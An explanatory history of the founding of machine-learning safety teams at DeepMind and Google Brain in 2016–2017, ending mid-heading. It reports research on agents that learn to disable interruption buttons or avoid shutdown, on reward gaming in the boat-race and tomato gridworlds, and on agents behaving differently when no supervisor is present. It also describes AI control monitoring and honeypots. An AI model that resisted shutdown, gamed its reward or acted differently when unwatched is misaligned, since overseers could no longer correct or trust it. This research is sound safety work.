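# How machine-learning safety teams were founded at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and Berkeley, 2016 to 2017

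## Background: DQN, AlphaGo and AI safety before 2016

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Until the mid-2010s, most people who worked on it full time were theorists at a few small institutes. In 2016 and 2017, researchers who built machine-learning systems began to do it as a paid job at three leading laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley. The laboratories were DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014; OpenAI, which launched in December 2015; and Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group.

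The years 2016 and 2017 came soon after two celebrated DeepMind results in which programs learned to play games: DQN, which learned Atari video games from the screen image, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players. The time between these successes and the first organised groups of machine-learning researchers working on safety depends a good deal on which dates one picks for each.

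### How a program learns a game from its score

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball knocks out. At each step, the agent receives the picture on the screen, makes one of the moves the game allows, and gets back a number, the reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) defined the reward as the change in the game score. Nobody tells the agent that bricks matter or that it should keep the paddle under the ball. It begins with random moves, some of which happen to break bricks, and training makes the moves that led to points more likely.

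The reward function is the rule that computes an agent's reward, which defines what the agent is trained to do. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on this function without doing what its designer wanted. Mnih and colleagues described an early case in their review of previous work on Atari games. Another team had evolved a separate neural network to play each game, and some of the resulting strategies raised the score by exploiting design flaws in the games.

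Mnih and colleagues altered the reward because the size of scores varies widely between games. During training, they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. They noted a drawback, which is that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one. Breakout gives more points for bricks in the upper rows, but the training reward treated all bricks alike. This did no harm in a video game, but it shows that even when a game provides a score, somebody has to decide what the agent will be rewarded for.

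### DQN

The difficulty in Breakout is that a good move may pay off only much later, in some games thousands of steps later. One standard remedy, Q-learning, has the agent estimate a value Q(s, a) for each move a in each situation s: the total future reward it can expect if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy a simple equation,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

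where r is the reward that arrives at once, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less. The agent starts with poor estimates, compares the two sides of the equation after each move, and adjusts its estimates to shrink the difference.

A table of such values would be impractical because it would need an entry for every possible history of screens. DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaced the table using deep learning, which trains a neural network of many layers by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The network took in the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output an estimated value for each legal move.

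Researchers had reasons to doubt that DQN, which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, would work. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon using reinforcement learning and a small neural network, but attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went badly, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge instead of settling on stable estimates. Most of the field returned to simpler, linear methods with hand-designed features. Part of DeepMind's answer was experience replay. The agent stored up to a million recent frames of experience and trained on random samples of them, so that it did not learn only from whatever had just happened. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that performance deteriorated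 severely when the team switched off experience replay.

DeepMind released the DQN preprint on 19 December 2013. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games it covered, and a human expert on three. The fuller version appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015 and covered 49 games, with the same network design and tuning parameters throughout. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outperformed previous machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49. In more than half, it played at over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. "Human-level", the phrase in the *Nature* paper's title, therefore describes DQN's performance in general, and it was well behind the tester in many games. In Breakout, it found a strategy that the developers thought surprisingly far-sighted. It dug a tunnel through one end of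 the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats the step from raw pixels to joystick moves as a major achievement and dates it to the 2013 paper. It also notes that for a long time systems could not play a few Atari games well, and that no system succeeded in 57 games until 2020.

### AlphaGo

Go was a harder target. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) attributed the game's reputation for difficulty to the enormous number of possible lines of play and how hard it is to judge a position. A program cannot search every line, and before 2015 the best programs played at amateur level.

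AlphaGo used two deep networks to narrow its search (Silver and Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo*). A policy network proposed likely moves, so the program looked at only a few continuations from each position. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not have to follow every line to the end of the game. The team first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from human games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time; the previous record was 44%. The program then used reinforcement learning, playing thousands of games against versions of itself and adjusting its networks toward the play that won. AlphaGo therefore owed part of its strength to human examples, whereas DQN had learned from the score alone. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the other leading Go programs.

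AlphaGo then played Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015, and won 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on the full board. The match took place behind closed doors, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Its public match against Lee Sedol ran in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best player of the past decade. AlphaGo won 4–1, securing the match with its third straight win on 12 March and losing only the fourth game.

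| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| DQN preprint, seven games | 19 December 2013 |
| DQN in *Nature*, 49 games | 26 February 2015 |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0, in private | 5–9 October 2015 |
| DeepMind announces AlphaGo | 27 January 2016 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | 9–15 March 2016 |

The DQN preprint appeared just over fourteen months before the *Nature* paper, so any lag counted from DQN can change by more than a year depending on which paper is the starting point. Specialists could read the preprint immediately, but the *Nature* paper reached a much wider public. The gap for AlphaGo was shorter. People inside DeepMind could have reacted to its win over Fan Hui from October 2015, but most people elsewhere didn't hear about it until 27 January 2016 or later.

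### Who worked on AI safety up to 2015

Few organisations worked on AI safety before 2016, and most of them were young. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began in 2000 under another name; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, from 2005; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, from 2011; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2013; and the Future of Life Institute, from 2014, which held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and later that year awarded research grants with money from Elon Musk. MIRI and FHI did nearly all of the work. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, and the whole field's at about $3.3 million in 2015. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,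 an August 2015 report by the funder Open Philanthropy, gives figures that look higher, with revenue of $1.24 million for MIRI in 2014 and a budget of roughly $1 million for FHI in 2013. The two sources are compatible because revenue is not spending, and because FHI also studied other dangers, while AI Impacts tried to count only the share of each budget that went to AI.

Very few people worked on AI safety before 2016. MIRI hired two full-time research fellows, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in April 2014, and its *2014 review* (2015) lists their hiring among the year's main achievements. MIRI doubled its core research team in 2015. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety research by 2025.

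Most of the technical work was theory. MIRI's agenda, whose text appears in the forum post *miri posts its technical research agenda link*, covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that such an agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), the topics under these headings included decision theory and logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning about mathematical statements one has not yet been able to prove or refute. None of this work required training a neural network. FHI focused on long-run strategic questions and did only limited technical work.

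Several accounts agree that machine learning was largely missing from early AI safety work. Open Philanthropy found in August 2015 that very little of the attention to AI risks came from researchers with substantial machine-learning expertise. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that FHI and MIRI had not focused much on applications to modern machine learning. AI Impacts also found little emphasis on deep learning in MIRI's agenda. The first two accounts are less independent than they look, because Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy on its report and then co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, where they had an interest in showing that their approach was new. But MIRI's descriptions of its own work also support the claim, so it seems reliable.

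Machine-learning researchers had long studied problems that bear on safety, such as how a robot can explore without doing damage, or how a system copes with data unlike its training data. Engineers had also formally verified the US federal aircraft collision-avoidance system. AI Impacts deliberately left such work out of its count, which included only people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. Before 2016 there were hardly any groups of machine-learning researchers whose declared job was safety. Amodei and colleagues suggested that some of the problems had attracted little study because an agent may have to be fairly sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and earlier agents were not.

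### What counts as the start of a safety group

An organisation's safety work can be said to begin when it first pays someone to do safety research, when it forms a named safety group, or when its staff publish their first technical paper on safety. The order of these events varies, and they can be years apart.

DeepMind's safety group started in June 2016, late 2016 or mid-2017, depending on what counts as its start, and counting from the first hire could make the date earlier still. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind* has an entry for 3 June 2016 on a paper about how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to resist interruption. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, so it shows that one DeepMind employee was working on safety, but not that there was a team. AI Impacts estimates that DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents in technical safety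 at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived. The estimate is based on anecdotal hiring information, not a figure from the company. The phrase "safety team" first appears in the DeepMind timeline under June 2017, but the compilers wrote later, so it is weak evidence for when the company itself began to use a name.

Each way of dating a safety team's founding has a weakness. A first hire is the earliest sign that an organisation will spend money on safety, but one person is not a group, and outsiders seldom learn the exact day. Papers have firm dates but appear months after the work starts, and people can write them alongside other jobs. *Concrete Problems* had authors at Google Brain and OpenAI in June 2016, yet AI Impacts put those laboratories at only 0.5 to 1.5 full-time equivalents in safety at the end of that year. A team may also get its name long after its members start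 work. A workable minimum for a safety team is two or more people in one organisation whose stated main job is AI safety research.

That definition excludes governance bodies, such as the AI ethics board that Google set up when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. Such a board oversees how a company develops and uses its technology; it does not design training methods or run experiments on agents. If the board counted, DeepMind's safety effort would date from about five weeks after the DQN preprint and more than a year before the *Nature* paper, leaving almost no delay to explain. DeepMind Ethics & Society, which the company launched on 4 October 2017, is a less clear case because it employed full-time researchers. However, they studied subjects such as algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons, and their unit was separate from the people working on the behaviour of learning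 agents.

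## DeepMind: from a part-time hire to a named safety group

DeepMind hired someone to work on AI safety about three years before it visibly had a safety group. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, told Patel in a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind made its first safety hire "back in 2013 or so". According to Legg, the researcher had already published on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of mental work that people can, but would only work on safety part-time because he thought that dropping his research on making AI more capable might damage his career.

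### When the group began

Legg was in a good position to know, because he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind existed and, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, spent much of his time on hiring when the company had around 400 staff. His story is also more believable because it doesn't flatter DeepMind. But he was recalling events from ten years earlier, and his "or so" means the hire could have come before or after the DQN preprint of December 2013.

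In the same interview, Legg said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group", which is hard to reconcile with his own account. DeepMind began in 2010, went roughly three years without a safety hire, and then had one part-time researcher rather than a group. He may have meant that some people at DeepMind had cared about safety from the beginning, which is plausible.

Legg did not name the first hire, whose identity does not seem to be public. Laurent Orseau, the DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the June 2016 paper on interrupting agents, fits the description. In 2011 he published papers with Mark Ring on agents that tamper with their own observations and agents that modify their own code. He also continued to work outside safety at DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists him as a co-author of a prize-winning paper on the theory of reinforcement learning.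 But other people may also fit, and no evidence ties Orseau to a start in 2013.

The next firm evidence is the interruption paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced on 1 June 2016, introducing Orseau as a DeepMind research scientist. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". The remark would be odd from a member of a long-established safety group, though he may have meant the whole field. The conference accepted the paper on 6 May, less than eight weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended. Conferences take weeks to review a paper, so the work probably began before the match.

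A named group appears in public in November 2016. On the 25th of that month, Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) reported three new members of DeepMind's "AI safety group":

- Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard, had worked as an engineer at Google, and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.
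- Jan Leike was also a research associate at FHI, and had written the prize-winning theory paper with Orseau.
- Pedro Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

Business Insider wrote that it was unclear when the group had formed, and DeepMind did not immediately reply to its questions. The article reproduced a tweet in which Krakovna said she had "just joined DeepMind's AI safety group" with two others, presumably Leike and Ortega. Going by the tweet, they arrived in or shortly before November 2016, but exact start dates are hard to establish. Her wording shows that an insider used the group's name at the time, and it implies that a group of some kind already existed before the three joined.

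DeepMind therefore made its first paid safety hire in about 2013, published its first technical safety paper in June 2016, and had a named group by November 2016 at the latest. By then, at least two people there had safety as their main job. Krakovna's LinkedIn profile listed her work as technical safety research, and Leike's website described his as working out how to give agents good objectives and the incentive to act in people's interests. DeepMind could have had two such people earlier, but there is no good evidence that it did. AI Impacts' estimate for the end of 2016 is consistent with this but adds little independent support, because it may have counted the same three hires.

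### The board that met once

While Legg was looking for researchers, DeepMind's leaders were also trying to put some outside check on how the company would use powerful AI. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the company written with its cooperation, describes these efforts. DeepMind's safety board met once, in August 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Four months later, both were among the backers of OpenAI, a direct competitor. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt that they had double-crossed him. DeepMind's leaders also sought independence from Google but failed to get it.

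These efforts concerned who would control the technology. They did not address the technical question of whether people could control a learning agent at all. Orseau and Armstrong worked on one part of that question.

### Safely Interruptible Agents

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked what an agent learns when people keep stopping it. Their example is a warehouse robot that can either stay indoors and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. The higher reward for carrying correctly reflects what the owners want. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for trying to carry a box is therefore 0.5, and even lower once the unrewarded step of going outside is counted, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

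The human rescues have changed the robot's task, even though the reward function has no mistake in it and the robot is not hacking it. In a worse case, an agent that loses reward whenever somebody presses its stop button could learn to disable the button. Trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would probably introduce a bias of its own.

**Putting the interruption inside the agent.** To the robot, a shutdown looks like a fact about the world: going outside sometimes ends in zero reward. Orseau and Armstrong proposed to leave the robot's observations alone and override its behaviour instead. An agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. During an interruption, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, π_INT, which might make it step back from a cliff edge or stand still. It then looks as though the agent itself had decided to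 stop. The chance that it takes some action a is

θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a).

Here I is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation and indicates whether an interruption is due, for instance because an operator has pressed the button. θ is the chance that the agent then obeys. The button is designed to fail sometimes because a robot that an operator always stopped in the doorway would never find out what lies beyond the door and could not learn the task. θ therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it over time.

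**The definition.** Take everything that has happened to the agent up to time t, interruptions included, and suppose that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Let V*(t) be the future reward that the best possible policy would expect from that point, and V(t) the future reward that the agent's own policy would expect. The agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the rule for interrupting it and whatever the override policy, there is a schedule of θ rising to 1 for which

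V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. A weaker version of the definition asks only that the average of this gap over time should shrink to zero. In the warehouse, the robot should eventually go back to carrying boxes however often people have brought it in from the rain, as though each shutdown had been the last.

The agent therefore has to act on a false belief, since people will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong used a world with two states to prove that an agent which correctly allows for future interruptions can fail their test. In state 1, the agent can take a reward of 0.9 and stay put, or take a reward of 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can earn another 1, but an operator may force it to make a move that pays 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, always taking the 1 is worth 2, and staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. If the override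 takes effect at least half the time, the route through state 2 is worth at most 1.75. The agent that plans for interruptions therefore stays in state 1 for good, where nobody interrupts it. In this example, an agent with accurate expectations avoids interruption because doing so maximises its reward.

**Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails.** After each move, Q-learning, the method behind DQN, shifts its estimate of that move's value towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which counts the best move in the next situation. Sarsa, an older relative of DQN, looks almost the same but shifts the estimate towards

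r + γ · Q(s′, a_next),

where a_next is the move that the agent actually makes next.

If the robot steps outside and an operator immediately overrides it, Q-learning scores that step by the best move available there, carrying a box, even though the robot never got to do it. Sarsa uses what the robot did next, the forced shutdown, so it lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent is doing something else, and Sarsa "on-policy" because it learns the value of what the agent actually does.

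Interruptions still affect which situations a Q-learning agent sees. The proof therefore requires the agent to try every move in every situation infinitely often, and Orseau and Armstrong gave schedules for exploration and for θ that guarantee this. Sarsa needs a small change so that it updates its estimates using a move drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. They called the modified version Safe-Sarsa and proved that it meets the definition.

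They also addressed an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward by being off. As a counterexample, they proved that the weaker form of the definition is satisfied by a modified version of an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one can build this agent, since its calculations are uncomputable. The proof shows that a highly intelligent agent doesn't have to resist interruption, but it gives no reason to expect that the agents people build won't resist it.

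All of these guarantees hold in the limit of endless training, so they give little assurance about how the agent will behave in the warehouse on a given day. One schedule sets θ to 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of time steps and c is a constant. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps. A schedule that counts visits to each situation can do better, with a failure rate of 1% after 10,000 visits, but the button would still be less reliable early in training, when an operator may also need it.

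The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. This excludes irreversible accidents, which are among the best reasons for having a stop button. The theorems further assume that the agent keeps its estimates in a table, whereas DQN uses a neural network. The paper's result for Q-learning therefore suggested that DQN-like agents might be safe to interrupt, but did not prove it.

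Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged further gaps. They did not know whether the method would extend easily to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as the reinforcement learning in AlphaGo. They also left aside interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every night. People would want the agent to prepare for these by putting its work in order, but an agent that acts as if no shutdown were coming would not.

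In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in February 2017, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the paper groundbreaking but described its topic as a subproblem of corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets its makers correct whatever they got wrong in building it, including its goals. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was already right, an assumption that the new safety group's next major paper dropped.

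### AI Safety Gridworlds

By November 2017 the group had enough members to write a paper together. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) had eight authors, all at DeepMind, including Orseau, Legg and the three people hired in 2016. They noted that shared sets of test problems had sped up other parts of machine learning, as the Atari games had in reinforcement learning, and that AI safety had no comprehensive set. They built one and released the code.

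A gridworld is a board of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent occupies one square and moves up, down, left or right. In most of the worlds it loses a point for each step, which encourages it to be quick, and gains 50 for reaching a goal square. A round lasts at most 100 steps. Because the worlds are so simple, an agent's failure in one has few possible explanations. Leike and colleagues argued that an algorithm that misbehaves in these worlds is unlikely to behave well in a complicated real setting.

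Each world has two scoring rules. The agent trains on the ordinary reward function, R, and never sees the performance function, R*, which measures what the designers actually want. In the boat race, for example, R gives 3 points whenever the agent enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, while R* counts progress around the track. An agent that moves back and forth over a single arrow makes no progress but collects as much reward as one that sails around the track. OpenAI researchers had seen a trained agent do something similar in a commercial boat-racing game.

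Leike and colleagues called a problem a specification problem if R and R* differ, meaning that the reward leaves out something people care about. They called it a robustness problem if the two are identical, so the reward is right but something in the world makes it hard to earn safely or reliably. They covered four problems of each type in nine worlds, because reward gaming (their name for reward hacking) has two worlds.

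They then trained two recent deep reinforcement learning agents. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, learned off-policy, as DQN did. A2C learned on-policy and adjusted its policy directly. The team trained each agent for a million steps in each world, repeated this from 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

| Problem | The world | Result |
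|---|---|---|
| *Specification* | | |
| Safe interruptibility | A square on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time; a button off the direct path disables it | A2C learned to press the button; Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions |
| Side effects | The shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
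| Reward gaming | The boat race | Both dithered instead of completing the race |
| Reward gaming | The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered; a bucket over its head makes them all look watered | Both used the bucket |
| *Robustness* | | |
| Self-modification | Whisky on the way to 50 points of gold pays 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank the whisky; the test did not apply to A2C |
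| Distributional shift | After training, the bridge across a lava lake shifts by one square | Both did badly, averaging −72.5 (Rainbow) and −78.5 (A2C) |
| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | A2C did almost optimally with all three; Rainbow ended up doing poorly against the enemy |
| Safe exploration | The agent must reach a goal on an island without ever touching the water | Both reached the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times in training |

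The failures in the specification worlds were expected. The agents did well on the reward they could see, but they had no way to learn about the hidden one. Leike and colleagues themselves raised the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a rule it has never observed. They replied that reward functions for real tasks will nearly always have gaps, and that people want agents to follow the intent of an objective rather than its literal specification. The results are best read as a baseline for later methods to improve on. They show what happens when an agent maximises a flawed reward, but not how often real rewards are flawed in these ways.

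The interruption world gave some experimental support to Orseau and Armstrong. Rainbow's off-policy learning left it indifferent to interruptions, as their theory had predicted, whereas A2C took a detour to switch them off. But Rainbow's indifference depended on a change the team made to its code, so that after an override it learned from the move the agent had actually made, not the one it had proposed.

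In the whisky world, the same property did harm. Q-learning assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step on, so Rainbow estimated the value of drinking as though it could walk straight to the gold afterwards, even though a drunk agent moves at random. When the team gave Rainbow Sarsa's update rule, it took its later random movements into account and learned to avoid the whisky. An agent that disregards forced departures from its plan is easy to interrupt, but it also fails to account for damage it does to itself. Neither learning rule was safe in both worlds, so a laboratory could not solve the problem just by choosing the right standard algorithm.

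Leike and colleagues thought that specification problems probably deserved priority. Ordinary training tends to solve robustness problems, because an agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, but an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. The remedy they discussed at most length was having the agent learn the reward function from people, as three of them had done that June in a joint experiment with OpenAI. They warned that this would not solve every specification problem, since an agent with a bucket on its head could still deceive itself, and a learned reward that is slightly wrong can still have loopholes.

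They also acknowledged that gridworlds can establish little. A test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none, and tuning an agent to pass these nine worlds would not count as progress. The suite omitted several subjects because they were hard to express on a small board, including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and how people can supervise agents on tasks too large to check in full.

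The acknowledgements show that the new group remained close to the older, theoretical institutes. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop the absent supervisor world, and the tomato world was based on a suggestion by Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. DeepMind added the practice of turning such ideas into programs and running current deep-learning agents on them.

### The group since 2017

In a review of the year on 21 December 2017, DeepMind (2017) wrote that it had "an established technical safety team". The following March, Leike said in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the team would love to hire more people with a doctorate in machine learning or similar experience, because it was shortest of people with that background. In 2013, Legg had faced difficulty because a capable researcher saw full-time safety work as a risk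 to his career. By 2018 the team was recruiting publicly and recommending a route into the field, and by 2019 it had three subteams.

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and the group's successor is the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. Its remit has grown well beyond research papers, and according to a 2025 recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, it sets the Google-wide approach to AGI safety through the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. The post described the team as small relative to Google and people as by far its scarcest resource.

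Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety since 2017, leads the team. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told Wiblin that the team now had plenty of ideas and that the hard part was putting them into Google's main model, Gemini. Each new version has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, command of many languages and willingness to follow instructions, and a change that improves safety can make the model worse on any of the others. The team's needs had therefore shifted toward software engineers who would put an obvious safeguard in place, and away from people who wanted to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. Shah also said that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

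Shah expects the medium-term case for Gemini's safety to rest largely on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model so that it could do little harm even if its aims were bad. Krakovna, one of the 2016 hires, now works on deceptive alignment and control on Shah's team, according to her profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Her work includes "honeypots", which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave when it appears that no one will notice. The absent supervisor world tested much the same behaviour in 2017, with an agent that could only move around a small board.

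Shah described the team as evidence that DeepMind's leaders care about safety, since the company did not have to pay for one. Those leaders have since changed. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis would step down as chief executive and become chairman. A Google spokesperson described this as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers, who spoke anonymously to Fortune for *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), saw it as another step in Google's gradual absorption of the laboratory, with power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

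## Google Brain: the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and what followed it

DeepMind had a named safety group by the end of 2016. Researchers at Google Brain, Google's other deep-learning laboratory, led the writing of a well-known paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out on 21 June 2016. In a later filmed conversation between the founders of Anthropic, an AI company that two of the paper's authors helped start, an early OpenAI employee remembered the paper as the first mainstream one on AI safety. But Brain does not seem to have built a team around it, and its first author left Brain within about ten weeks of publication.

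### How the paper came about

Six people wrote the paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman worked at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Paul Christiano listed UC Berkeley as his affiliation, although he did a minority of his work as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. He also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), which credited Brain researchers with leading the project.

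Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had talked to Open Philanthropy about machine learning in general more than a year earlier, in March and April 2015. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), mention the risks of AI in a single line, in a list of goals that industry might neglect. The notes also record a complaint that the field spent very little time thinking about its effects on society.

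Amodei was then working on speech recognition at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In an interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), he traced his interest in safety to that job. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speech in quiet rooms did very well on similar recordings but terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google, he saw the company's photo software label black people as gorillas, a harmful mistake that nobody had intended and that the software could not recognise as offensive. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, where a system acts on the world and can do more damage.

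He looked for earlier research on such failures and found a fair amount, but it was scattered across largely unrelated subfields, and much of it predated modern neural networks. He also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than people and found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kinds of systems that people were already building. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the two literatures.

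It is unclear exactly when the writing began. Amodei remembers starting the paper at Google, and he was still at Baidu on 28 April 2015. In the founders' conversation, a former journalist recalled trying to interview him at a conference in 2015, and Amodei replied that he thought he had been writing *Concrete Problems* while at Google. If he meant that he was already writing it when they met, the project began before the public had heard of AlphaGo. But the exchange is imprecise, and both men were recalling events from at least seven years earlier.

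In that conversation, Amodei gave a less lofty account of his motives than he had in 2016. He said he had been procrastinating on another project, which he had since forgotten. He and Olah decided to write down some open problems in safety, a subject people usually discussed in very abstract terms, and connect them to the machine learning of the day.

Another founder, who appears from the Anthropic transcript to be Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

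The paper's acknowledgements support this. Amodei and colleagues thanked 29 people for feedback or discussion, including Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain; Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They also thanked the Brain team for encouraging them to publish. In the founders' conversation, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who was among those thanked, offered an explanation for this caution. He thought past disappointments had left AI researchers wary of any ambitious idea, and that people had to believe AI could become very powerful before they would worry about safety.

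### Accidents without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task did something harmful and unexpected. They traced accidents to three sources:

- The designer chose the wrong objective, so the system would do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Side effects and reward hacking belong here.
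- The designer can judge the system's behaviour correctly but cannot afford to do it often. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the system does harm while it is still learning, or because it learned from poor or unrepresentative data. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong here.

The definition excludes deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues put in a separate list of related problems, along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and economic policy.

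Amodei and colleagues also set superintelligence aside. Much of the public discussion of accidents, including Bostrom's 2014 book, had been about a machine that is far more intelligent than people and pursues a badly chosen goal. Amodei and colleagues did not call this impossible, but they argued that people can discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI took on more important work. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as minor issues at present that would become important in future systems.

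"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three trends as reasons to start the work in 2016: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. The 2015 notes had mentioned DeepMind's Atari results but placed reinforcement learning among the areas that might matter later, once researchers had used up the easier gains elsewhere. The June 2016 paper listed it first and cited video games and Go in its opening sentence as examples of rapid progress.

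"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews earlier work, suggests remedies and proposes tests, but contains no experiments. It illustrates the five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

### Side effects

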